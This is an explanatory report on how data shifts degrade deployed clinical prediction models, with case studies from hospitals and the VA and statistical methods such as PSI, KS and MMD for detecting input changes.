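# Detecting and responding to data changes in deployed medical AI, and standards for automatic updates

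## How a deployed clinical model gets its data

A clinical prediction model is software that uses facts about a patient (age, pulse, laboratory results) to compute the probability of an event such as sepsis, kidney injury, readmission or death. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients. A hospital then connects it to the electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores and displays patient data, and the model scores patients during their stay. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports from a national survey that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within the EHR in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness.

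The records keep changing after developers finish building a model. Hospitals upgrade their software, laboratories replace analysers and code lists, doctors change how they treat patients, and the mix of patients varies with the seasons. A data shift is any change between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives. Shifts usually trigger no error message, and the model still returns a normal-looking score. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) therefore write of "silent failures" in *dashi*, a paper on software for measuring such shifts. Noticing a shift, finding its cause and deciding who may alter the model in response all require some knowledge of how data reaches the model.

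### From the bedside to the screen

The data feed is the chain of interfaces, codes and mappings that carries data from hospital systems to a model. For example, a nurse draws a patient's blood at six in the morning to measure creatinine, a waste product of muscle. The kidneys clear creatinine from the blood, so a high level suggests kidney failure, which sepsis can cause. An hour later, the laboratory's computer sends the result to the electronic health record (EHR) as a structured message, with one field for the value and another for the test's code.

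LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes) is an international catalogue that gives each kind of laboratory test or clinical measurement its own code. Many laboratories also use their own codes. According to LOINC's guide, a receiving system cannot interpret these until somebody maps them to codes it knows. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) assigns this job to a data engineer from the EHR supplier or the hospital's IT department, who has to know how each ward has recorded things over the years. The mapping is easy to get wrong. If one configuration of the software lists a "CVC" and the next a "central venous catheter", and the mapping covers only the first, catheters disappear from the data on the day of the change. A typing error in a catalogue can have the same effect.

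The next step is a request for a prediction, which Albu and colleagues describe as triggered either by an event, such as a new laboratory result, or by a timer. The EHR gathers the patient's data and sends it to a prediction service, usually through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). HL7's *FHIR Specification* defines FHIR as a standard for exchanging healthcare information electronically, built from units called resources. The service turns the raw entries into features, the numbers that the model takes as input. For creatinine, these might be the latest value, the change since yesterday and a marker for "no result". The model converts the features into a risk, which the EHR displays as an alert or as a flag in the patient's chart.

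The live data pipeline must process data exactly as the developers processed the historical data, and mismatches can go unnoticed. For example, a blood test result becomes available some time after the blood is collected. If developers align their training data by collection time, they give the model results that a live system would not have yet. Similarly, if researchers correct mistakes in the training data by hand, the live model will still receive data with the same kinds of mistakes.

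In practice, the chain has more steps than the outline suggests. The University of California San Diego runs a model called COMPOSER, which estimates the risk that an emergency department patient will develop sepsis, a dysregulated response to infection, within four hours. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the chain. A platform in a commercial cloud tracks who is in the department by reading the hospital's admission and transfer messages, which use an older HL7 format. Every hour, the platform fetches those patients' data through FHIR and passes the features to the model. It then writes the score to a table in the chart, again in the older format, and a nurse who opens a high-risk patient's chart sees an alert. Stanford built its chain inside its EHR, Epic. In *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues,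 2023), twelve models computed a score whenever a clinician clicked a certain button. They ran in shadow mode, meaning on live data but without showing the output to clinicians.

Not every hospital data connection uses FHIR. *Hospital Use of APIs to Enable Data Sharing* (2026), a US government brief on 2024 survey data, found that 83% of hospitals provided EHR data to outside technology for at least one clinical purpose, but only 39% did so through a standards-based interface. The rest relied on suppliers' proprietary interfaces and older methods, and each of those connections needs separate maintenance.

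### Who controls which part

The manufacturer of a model decides which inputs and codes it reads and what formula it applies. The EHR supplier writes the record software and its interfaces, and issues the upgrades. The hospital buys the laboratory system, keeps the local code lists, and decides what nurses record and who receives the model's alerts. One organisation often fills two of these roles. Chang and colleagues found that among US hospitals with predictive AI in 2024, 80% used models from their EHR supplier, 52% used models from third parties and 50% used their own, with many using more than one kind.

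So a change that one party makes for good reasons can impair another party's model. The manufacturer may never hear that the hospital has a new laboratory system, and the hospital may never have seen a list of the codes that the model reads. IT staff are the most likely to know about a new interface, but in the same survey they were the group that hospitals least often named as accountable for evaluating predictive AI (41%).

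A locked model's formula stays fixed until people release a new version. An automatic update is a change to a deployed model that software makes without a person approving it. Retraining alone does not make an update automatic, because people can still inspect the result before releasing it. In San Diego, Boussina and colleagues set performance thresholds below which retraining would begin, under what they call a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). They had not needed to use the plan when they reported. Locking fixes only the formula, so a locked model can give identical patients different scores after the laboratory changes a code.

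### What counts as a good prediction

In a hypothetical hospital, a sepsis model scores 500 admissions a week, once each. Of these patients, 20 (4%) develop sepsis. A creatinine result is available for 400 (80%), and no doctor ordered the test for the other 100.

To judge the model, the hospital needs an outcome label for each patient, which records what actually happened so that it can be compared with the prediction. For sepsis, the label has to be constructed from other data in the record. Boussina and colleagues counted a patient as septic if the record showed a suspected infection, defined as a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, and a rise of two points or more in SOFA, a score of organ failure. The label is therefore not available until days after the prediction, and it depends on doctors' decisions to order cultures and give antibiotics. SOFA also includes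 creatinine, so a fault in the creatinine feed can corrupt both the model's input and the label. Billing codes are easier to obtain, but Albu and colleagues warn that coders usually enter them after discharge, without recording when the illness began, and that hospitals code some conditions too rarely and others too often.

Once labels are available, the hospital can measure two separate things. The first is discrimination, the model's ability to rank patients. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a patient with the outcome scores higher than one without it. In the invented hospital, each week's 20 septic and 480 other patients form 9,600 pairs of one septic and one other patient. An AUROC of 0.80 means that the septic patient has the higher score in 7,680 of those pairs, counting each tie as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is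 no better than chance.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. About one in ten patients given a 10% risk should develop sepsis, and the 500 predicted risks of an average week should add up to about 20. A model can lose calibration without losing discrimination. If every score is halved, each pair of patients stays in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.80. But the predicted total drops to 10, and an alert threshold that suited the old scores now misses more patients.

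Neither figure measures how often an alert is right. COMPOSER had a very high AUROC of 0.938 to 0.945 in emergency departments. Its developers set the alert threshold to reach a sensitivity of 80%, so it catches four in five septic patients. At that setting, its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that concern a patient who really has the condition, was 20.1% in earlier work by the same group, so about four in five alerts were false. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate among the many patients without it can produce more false alerts than true ones.

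### Three ways for data to shift

Write x for a patient's inputs and y for the outcome, with y = 1 for sepsis and y = 0 for none. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination occurs, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) is the mix of inputs, and P(y | x) is the risk for a patient with given inputs, which the model tries to estimate. P(y) is how common the outcome is, and P(x | y) is the mix of inputs among patients with a given outcome. Fernández-Narro and colleagues define the three standard kinds of data shift by which of these factors changes and which stays the same.

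In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. If the hospital opens a ward for the very old, more 85-year-olds arrive, but an 85-year-old with a given set of results has the same risk as before. The model remains correct for these patients if it learned their risk correctly, but it may have seen too few of them in training to do so.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. The outcome becomes more or less common, but patients with sepsis, for example, look the same as before. A bad winter might double a hospital's sepsis rate from 4% to 8%. The overall odds of sepsis would then rise from 4:96 to 8:92, a factor of 2.09. By Bayes' rule, the odds for a patient whose score of 20% was accurate before would rise by the same factor, from 0.25 to 0.52. That patient's true risk would now be 34%, but the model would still return 20%. The AUROC would not change, because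 it compares the scores of septic patients with those of other patients, and the distribution of scores within each group stays the same.

Concept shift means that P(y | x) itself changes, so the same inputs imply a different risk. A new treatment can cause this by preventing an outcome that used to follow from a given set of results. A new disease can also cause it. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* cites a US hospital where COVID-19 altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. The risk for given inputs also changed in the winter example, but there, applying the same correction to every patient's odds fixes the scores. That may not work after a concept shift.

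Real shifts rarely fit these definitions exactly. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping the condition that P(y | x) stays fixed under covariate shift, because an unmeasured factor may influence both the inputs and the outcome. This looser definition probably describes hospitals better, but the stricter ones are still worth keeping because they separate problems that need different fixes.

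### The laboratory system is replaced

Now the invented hospital replaces its laboratory system. Doctors order as many creatinine tests as before and see every result in the chart. But LOINC has more than one code for creatinine. Find-A-Code's *Creatinine*, a page in an online code directory, lists 2160-0 for creatinine in blood serum or plasma by mass and 14682-9 for the same in moles. The old system sent every result as 2160-0, the only code the model reads, but the new one sends half as 14682-9.

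The model now receives only 200 of the 400 creatinine results each week. The share of admissions for which it has a creatinine result falls from 80% to 40%, and the number of patients with "no result" rises from 100 to 300. The hospital's label query reads both codes, so the weekly count of septic patients stays at 20.

This is concept shift by the definition above, although it looks like covariate shift because the mix of inputs has changed and the patients have not. Doctors tend not to order creatinine for people who seem well, so a model can learn that a missing result means low risk. Suppose that 18 of the 20 septic patients had the test and 2 did not. Before the change, the risk among patients without a result was 2 in 100, or 2%. Afterwards that group also contains 200 patients whose results did not reach the model. If the codes are spread among patients at random, 9 of those 200 are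 septic, and the group's risk rises to 11 in 300, or 3.7%. A missing result now means nearly twice the risk, although nothing about sepsis has changed.

Adding the second code to the model's list could fix the problem, but it would make things worse if the units were not converted. An ordinary creatinine result of 1 milligram per decilitre is about 88 micromoles per litre, so the model would receive 88 when it should receive 1.

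## What happens to models when record systems and practice change

Changes like the invented hospital's new laboratory code also happen in real hospitals, and researchers have measured how several of them affected clinical models. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) sorts the causes of dataset shift into three groups. The first is technology, which includes new scanners, laboratory tests, code lists and record software. The second is population and setting, which includes new treatments, seasons, epidemics and changes in who the patients are, such as when an urban hospital buys rural practices. The third is behaviour, which includes what people do and what they record. For example, hospitals recorded sepsis more often after payment rules set it apart from other causes of death.

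*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) gives the view of a working group hosted by the MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK. The group sorts changes by which probability distribution changed, so its categories don't match those of the first scheme. A switch to a new list of diagnosis codes is a technology change in the first scheme and "concept drift" in the second. The working group also counts any change in P(x) as covariate drift, even if P(y | x) changes with it. A scanner upgrade that alters image brightness therefore counts as covariate drift, although it is concept shift by the stricter definition because the same pixel values now imply a different risk. The statistical label helps in choosing a remedy, but a hospital usually learns the cause first.

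### A new record system in intensive care

In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced Philips CareVue, the record software in its intensive care units, with MetaVision. The units' records from 2001 to 2012 make up MIMIC-III, a database that researchers have used to train many models. The public version hides the dates, so most of those researchers mixed the years at random and could not see the effect of the switch. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained the year of each record under a special agreement.

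The researchers used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 first stays in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die there and whether the stay would exceed three days. For each year from 2003 onwards, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year, as a hospital would if it retrained annually.

Both systems labelled each kind of measurement with an item number, but they shared no numbers. Heart rate was item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision. All the items used by a model fitted to CareVue were therefore empty in the new records, and the model had not been trained on the items that replaced them. The random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) had an AUROC for predicting death that was 0.29 lower in its worst test year than in its first.

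Nestor and colleagues then tried a different input. Using clinical knowledge, they sorted the 181 raw items into 68 groups, converted each group to a common unit and averaged the values. Both heart rate items went into one group, and so did glucose from a finger prick, from serum and from whole blood. The losses shrank for all four kinds of model:

| Model predicting death in intensive care | Largest loss of AUROC, raw items | Largest loss of AUROC, grouped items |
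|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for time series) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (another, with special handling of missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Grouping worked because the model's inputs kept their meaning when the software changed. The "heart rate" column, for example, still had numbers in it. Each patient has only a few of the possible tests, so more than 90% of the raw values were missing, and grouping reduced that to 78%. The same grouping would have protected the creatinine input in the invented hospital.

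Alternatives that took less work were less effective. Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing many columns into a few, performed worse than the raw items. Software that grouped items by matching their descriptions to a medical vocabulary somewhat helped two of the four kinds of model. With yearly retraining on the raw items, only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data.

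The loss of 0.29 is best read as the effect of replacing a record system without doing the mapping. A real hospital would probably notice if every input went blank on the same day. The table also does not show the work behind the grouping, which people who knew both systems had to draw up by hand and would have to extend for the next system. A subtler result of the study may matter more for reading other papers. The random forest on raw items had an AUROC of 0.82 when the years were mixed at random, but averaged 0.76 when tested on later years. Testing a model on shuffled records therefore tends to overstate its performance.

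### New codes for diagnoses

Seven years after that switch, American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the code list for diagnoses. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) describes sepsis models trained on MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III, using the inputs that the companies Epic and Dascena had published for their own products. The models with Epic's inputs, which included ICD codes, lost 0.08 to 0.20 of AUROC over the years, while those with Dascena's more stable inputs lost 0.02 to 0.05. Retraining the models with Epic's inputs without ICD codes reduced the loss by 0.15, so the new codes probably caused most of the decline.

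These models were replicas of the companies' models, which are not public, and a hospital might have retrained its model in the meantime. The same work also found that intensive care staff took microbiology samples differently in the last years of data, which moved the recorded onset of sepsis later. A change like that alters the outcome label as well as the inputs.

Finlayson and colleagues also warn about routine EHR updates that quietly redefine a variable and about new documentation templates, but their letter has no figures for either. The 2008 switch still seems to be the most closely measured change of a whole record system, although hospitals have replaced a lot of software since then.

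### The research copy and the live feed

A model can also lose accuracy on its first day of use, before anything in the hospital has changed, because developers usually work from a tidied copy of the records. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) found a way to separate this effect from the effect of time. Their model at the University of Michigan estimates an inpatient's daily risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection. The university's research copy of the records receives data a day to a week late, after much processing, while the live feed is delayed by less than eight hours.

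The team ran the model in shadow mode from July 2020 to June 2021, on 26,864 hospital stays with 188 infections. Afterwards they extracted the same year again from the research copy. Together with the previous year's research data, this gave three AUROCs for one unchanged model:

- 2019–20, research copy: 0.778
- 2020–21, research copy: 0.783
- 2020–21, live feed: 0.767

The total gap splits into a part due to time and a part due to the feed:

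0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

On these figures, the live feed accounted for the whole loss in the model's ability to rank patients, and the passage of a year, in the middle of a pandemic, slightly improved that ability. But neither the total gap (95% confidence interval −0.033 to 0.056) nor the part due to the feed is statistically significant, so the method is more valuable than the result.

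The result was the opposite for the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome. It worsened from 0.163 to 0.189, and nearly all of that came with the change of year. Ötles and colleagues treat this as a loss of calibration. But both figures are oddly high for an outcome that affects 0.6% of patients, since a model that gave everybody a risk of 0.6% would have a Brier score of about 0.006. The model's predicted risks were therefore far too high to serve as probabilities in either year, and the worsening is weak evidence about calibration.

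The team's search for the inputs at fault is more useful to an engineer. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the two sources at least once, and 20% differed in more than 1% of cases. Most of these differences had little effect. But when the team took data from the first half of the study and replaced only the live medication histories with those from the research copy, the AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.787. The live histories had to be pieced together from late and recent tables, and they depended on admission-type codes that can change during a stay.

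The study also recorded an interface fault. Between mid-December 2020 and February 2021, the feed of admissions, discharges and transfers fell behind, and on 10 of the 356 days the model produced no scores. Forty-six stays had very different scores from the two sources, and 41 of those stays included many of the days without scores. No clinician was relying on the model, so the outage harmed nobody.

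Sometimes a model loses accuracy because of how a hospital's data were extracted. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), a paper on tracing such losses, includes a readmission model that moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, one that serves many poor and uninsured patients. The model lost accuracy partly because the two hospitals had extracted one input, on patients' encounters, in different ways, although the difference in patients had seemed an obvious reason. Once the researchers corrected that input, the shift in inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup.

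### New test kits and scanner software

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli provider, uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should follow up first. After March 2023 its laboratories measured LDH, an enzyme that damaged cells release, with a new kit, and the recorded values gradually shifted. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit's monitoring of the model's inputs caught the change. Clalit then ran the model on past data at three-month intervals, with and without a correction for the new kit. The paper notes that a change in a more important input could have affected the scores, which implies that this one did not. A monitor can therefore correctly detect a shift that has no consequence for patients.

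Changes to imaging equipment have had larger effects. Rotalinti and colleagues cite an evaluation by de Vries and others of an AI system for breast screening. A software update to the mammography machine tripled the share of women whom the AI would have recalled for further tests, although the AI had not changed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services. A trial run on live data at 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service, which did not affect care, then revealed a shift that required a new threshold.

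### COVID-19 and the sepsis alerts

Many American hospitals use the sepsis model that Epic supplies with its EHR. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan switched off the model's alerts because nurses reported getting too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether alerts had increased at Michigan and other hospitals, counting at most one alert per patient per day.

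Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the 24 hospitals had 10,159 inpatients and 953 alerts a day, so 9% of patients triggered an alert. Three weeks after the first case, the number of inpatients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, but daily alerts had risen by 43% to 1,363, so 21% of patients triggered one. Two weeks later, there were 1,504 alerts a day.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains part of the higher percentage. If the 3,525 missing patients had all been people who never triggered alerts, and nothing else had changed, the same 953 alerts would have come from 14% of patients. The rest of the rise occurred either because more patients were truly in danger or because the model was mistaking COVID-19 for sepsis.

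Finlayson and colleagues take the second view. They call the alerts spurious and attribute them to the changed link between fever and bacterial sepsis, the example of concept shift given earlier. One of them chaired the hospital committee that made the decision, so their account is well informed, but they do not report how many alerts were false. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy either. They point out that even correct alerts might have helped little, since hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. Michigan's decision was reasonable given what the nurses could see, but the episode is weaker evidence that the model's accuracy collapsed than its fame suggests.

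### Slower changes over several years

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a formula that the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses to score over five million people for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. The VA had fitted the formula to 2016 data. The study applied it to each December's patients from 2016 to 2020 and counted the top 10% of scores as high risk.

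From 2016 to 2018 no measure changed significantly. Over the whole period, however, the positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, meaning that about 14 of every 100 people flagged were later admitted or died, down from 18. Kolla and colleagues report 18,288 more false positives, an increase of about 4%. They link the fall in predictive value to the pandemic.

The study's yearly figures suggest a less dramatic explanation, which is that the outcome became rarer, falling from 3.76% of veterans to 2.97%. The score always flags a tenth of the population, and that group kept including about 48% of the people who had the outcome. With those two numbers fixed, the rarer outcome alone would have lowered the positive predictive value to about 14.4%. The ranking of patients had hardly deteriorated. This looks like label shift, which also fits the study's finding that refitting the model without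 the inputs that had shifted most did not reduce the decline. The timing also makes the decline hard to attribute to the pandemic. Most of it came between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019, whose outcomes the VA had counted by March 2020, when the pandemic had only just reached American hospitals.

Older work on VA hospitals had already found this combination of steady ranking and worsening risk estimates. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compared seven kinds of model for predicting hospital-acquired kidney injury and death within 30 days of admission. All of them kept their discrimination but lost calibration. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives figures for the kidney models, which were trained on admissions from 2003 and tested on patients admitted up to 2012. Their AUROC stayed near 0.75, but they increasingly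 overestimated risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Davis found that random forests and neural networks drifted less than regression models.

Overestimation can become severe. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, and the same article reports its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted 5.6% mortality, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died, so predicted mortality had risen from 1.4 to 2.7 times actual mortality. Presumably surgeons were operating on patients with higher risk scores and also getting better results.

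*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* illustrates the effect of such changes with a sepsis model trained on intensive care data from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019, with an alert at a predicted risk of 10%. Among 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have on patients from 2008–2010.

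### Models that held up

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium in different hospitals and found no significant change in AUROC over the years. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but decision curve analysis, which weighs correctly flagged patients against false alarms at each possible alert threshold, showed no effect on the models' usefulness. Some of the team work for Dedalus HealthCare, a hospital software supplier with an interest in the result.

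*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews other long studies, with mixed results. Four models that predicted deaths from 1.83 million hospital discharge records in Maryland remained effective for more than a year and then declined gradually. Five models for British heart surgery showed strong evidence of decline between 2012 and 2019. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, a 2026 study of a model for deaths after surgery, the AUROC in live use was significantly but only modestly lower than in the original data, and still high. Part of that difference may come from the patients, since the original data included people who had surgery without staying overnight.

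A model's age alone is therefore a poor guide to when it will fail. The VA's score was steady for two years and then lost much of its positive predictive value within a year. A new code list can make a model less accurate overnight, while a falling death rate may take a decade to make a risk estimate useless. Retraining on a fixed date would be too late after a code list change and might be unnecessary for a model like the one in Maryland during its first year.

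### How common is failure?

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because that would require following a representative sample of deployed models for a set time and including those that had no problems. Most US hospitals use predictive AI, but the evidence comes from a small and unusual group of institutions. Three of the studies use the MIMIC databases, so their data come from intensive care at a single Boston hospital. Others come from the VA, which has kept national electronic records for decades, or from university hospitals with their own research teams.

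Published studies probably overstate the harm that record changes do to models in some ways and understate it in others. Studies on old records often leave a model unchanged for years and feed it raw codes, which a careful hospital would avoid, and a large decline is easier to publish than stable performance. But hospitals cannot report faults they never notice, and faults that an IT department fixes quickly may never be published.

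Interviews can uncover some of these unpublished cases. In the 2025 study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, people who work with medical AI commonly reported drift. But the first example quoted is a model that worked for one group of patients and failed in others. The model may have had this serious fault from the start.

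## Detecting change from input data alone

A hospital can check a model's inputs on the day they arrive, but the outcome labels needed to measure accuracy may take days or months to arrive. A change in the inputs is therefore often the earliest warning. The checks range from counting messages to running statistical tests that compare this week's patients with those in the training data.

### Checks on the data feed

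The simplest checks compare the data feed with what hospital staff already know about it. The invented hospital scores 500 admissions a week, or about 71 a day. If patients arrive independently, the daily number of scores has a standard deviation of about 8, the square root of 71. Fewer than 45 scores in a day would therefore be suspicious, and a day with none would probably mean a connection had failed.

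Software can also check the content of the messages. For each input, it can count the patients without a value, compare the stated unit with the expected one and reject values outside a permitted range. For creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, a range of 0.1 to 30 would exclude a value of 88 that was left in micromoles per litre. Software can also list codes that are new to the feed. Some warnings come from people, such as a supplier's notice of a new software version, but these help only if they reach somebody who knows which models use data from that software.

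When the invented hospital replaces its laboratory system, only some of these checks detect the change. The number of laboratory messages stays the same because the laboratory still sends 400 creatinine results a week. The unit and range checks find nothing either, since results with the new code never reach the model. But the share of patients without a result rises from 20% to 60%, and code 14682-9 appears on the list of new codes on the first day. The list is more useful here because it also points to the cause.

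### Control Tower at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic's Control Tower model predicts which inpatients at two hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota, will need palliative care. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) describes how the model's developers monitored it. The model had 126 features and ran about 80,000 times a day. The team spent six months building a monitoring page, and four members took monthly turns checking it every Monday and Thursday. A check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong. The Monday check caught faults from the weekend, and the Thursday check left time for repairs before the next weekend.

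The page showed the number of predictions per day, the share of missing values for each feature, and the distributions of the features and the model's scores. It compared the past two weeks with the training data and kept a history back to the model's launch. Analysts could see how important each feature was to the model, so they knew which shifts to investigate first.

Faust lists 14 problems from August 2019 to May 2023, a partial list gathered from old emails. Most were infrastructure failures. A database stopped responding every night while it updated, and one morning's scores were wrong because the update ran late. Somebody scheduled a server reboot without telling the team. The model produced errors after an upgrade of the Epic record software in April 2021, and in November 2022 a reorganised store of diagnosis codes broke one of the model's queries. Such faults are usually easy to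 notice because software returns an error.

The fault with troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases, was harder to notice. The team saw troponin tests gradually decline among the model's inputs. Mayo's clinicians were still ordering the test, but they had adopted a new laboratory code that did not exist in the training data, so the model did not count results that carried it. The team mapped the new code to the old feature, and the log records the repair in July 2021. The fault resembles the creatinine fault at the invented hospital, except that the numbers did not jump on any single day.

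The team also agreed on four colours to tell clinicians the tool's status. Blue meant normal operation, and green meant a minor change to the screen. Yellow meant that quality might be reduced, for example because the scores were a day old, and clinicians could decide whether to use them. Red meant that staff should not use the tool, for example because an input was missing. While IT staff were on furlough during the pandemic, faults that they would normally have fixed the same day took up to a week to repair.

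### When a field keeps its format but changes its meaning

A feed check applies a rule to each value, so a value that obeys the rule passes even if its meaning has changed. For example, if a hospital starts recording weight in pounds without changing the field's label, a 68-kilogram patient's weight is entered as 150, which is also a plausible weight in kilograms. Similarly, a field called "antibiotics started" might hold the time of the first dose before an upgrade and the time of the doctor's order afterward. The field keeps its name and code and still contains a valid time, but the model now treats patients as having received antibiotics earlier than they did.

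Banks have the same difficulty with credit scores. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues describe a score that treats recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender screens the whole population for marketing, everyone gains an enquiry and looks riskier, even though their actual risk hasn't changed.

Comparing many records often reveals a change that no single record would show. For example, if weights switch from kilograms to pounds, the average more than doubles. Statistical tests compare recent data with a reference set, such as the training data, to find differences like this. They cannot show whether the patients have changed or only how the hospital measures them, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out, so someone still has to find the cause.

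### Testing one input at a time

The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring. An analyst divides an input's values into groups and calculates the share of patients in each. If q is a group's share in the reference data and p its share in the new data, then

PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q)

where the sum runs over all the groups. Identical distributions give 0. For creatinine in the invented hospital, the analyst can use two groups, patients without a result and patients with one:

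- No result: (0.60 − 0.20) × ln(0.60 / 0.20) = 0.44
- Result: (0.40 − 0.80) × ln(0.40 / 0.80) = 0.28

The PSI is therefore 0.72. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change, so this shift is far above the upper limit. The limits vary. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper one at 0.2.

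These cut-offs have little theoretical basis. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use them without reference to error rates, and *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) calls them arbitrary constants. How high the PSI rises by chance depends on the number of patients and groups. If the reference shares are fixed and the population is stable, the PSI multiplied by the number of new patients approximately follows a chi-square distribution. The value that the PSI exceeds by chance one time in twenty is then 0.008 for a weekly check with two groups and 500 patients, and 0.24 for a daily check with ten groups and 71 patients. A cut-off of 0.25 is about 32 times the weekly value but barely above the daily one.

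A fixed cut-off can also miss a serious fault. The PSI for missing creatinine reaches 0.25 only when about 43% of patients have no result, so the new laboratory system could send more than a quarter of its results with the unread code without triggering the alarm.

The PSI also depends on the units in which shares are entered. In *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) compared Americans diagnosed with cancer in different years. Their largest PSI was 2.96, for the change in age between 2000 and 2016. But they entered shares as percentages (13.9 instead of 0.139), which makes the result 100 times too large for the usual cut-offs. The correct value is about 0.03, which counts as no substantial change. They conclude that the population changed moderately to substantially, but none of their comparisons reaches even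 the lower cut-off after correction.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test works on ordered values without grouping them. Let F(z) be the share of patients whose value is at most z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new shares at any z:

D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose a new analyser reads slightly high, so that 48% of creatinine results are at or below 1.0 milligram per decilitre instead of 60%. D is then at least 0.12. With 400 new results and a very large reference set, D would exceed 0.068 by chance only one time in twenty, so the test raises an alarm. But the test would not detect the lost laboratory codes if they were spread among patients at random, because the results that still arrive would have the same distribution as before. The only sign of the fault would be the number of missing values.

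In large samples, the KS test flags trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine 100,000 bank customers, half of them men, and a later sample of the same size with 50.5% men. The test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, so a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 670 samples. They suggest measuring the size of the change instead, for example with the overlap, which takes the smaller of each group's two shares and adds them up. The overlap is 99.5% for the bank's customers and 60% for missing creatinine. A manager can understand that figure without knowing statistics, but somebody still has to decide how much overlap is enough.

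### Testing the inputs together

Testing each input separately can miss a change in how the inputs are related. If an interface attached each patient's creatinine result to the next patient on the list, the overall distributions of creatinine and age would stay the same, but the high creatinine values would no longer be attached to the patients with failing kidneys. To detect this fault, a test has to compare patients' inputs in combination.

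One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) include in *Failing Loudly*, a comparison of detection methods. It starts with a similarity score for any two patients a and b, known as a kernel:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the two patients' inputs, and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Identical patients score 1, and very different ones score close to 0. The test then compares average similarities:

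MMD² = mean k(old, old) + mean k(new, new) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

If nothing has changed, earlier patients resemble later ones as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to 0. If the average similarity is 0.5 within each group but 0.4 between the groups, the result is 0.2. To test whether chance could explain this, software pools all the patients, randomly splits them into two groups many times, and counts how often the result is at least as large.

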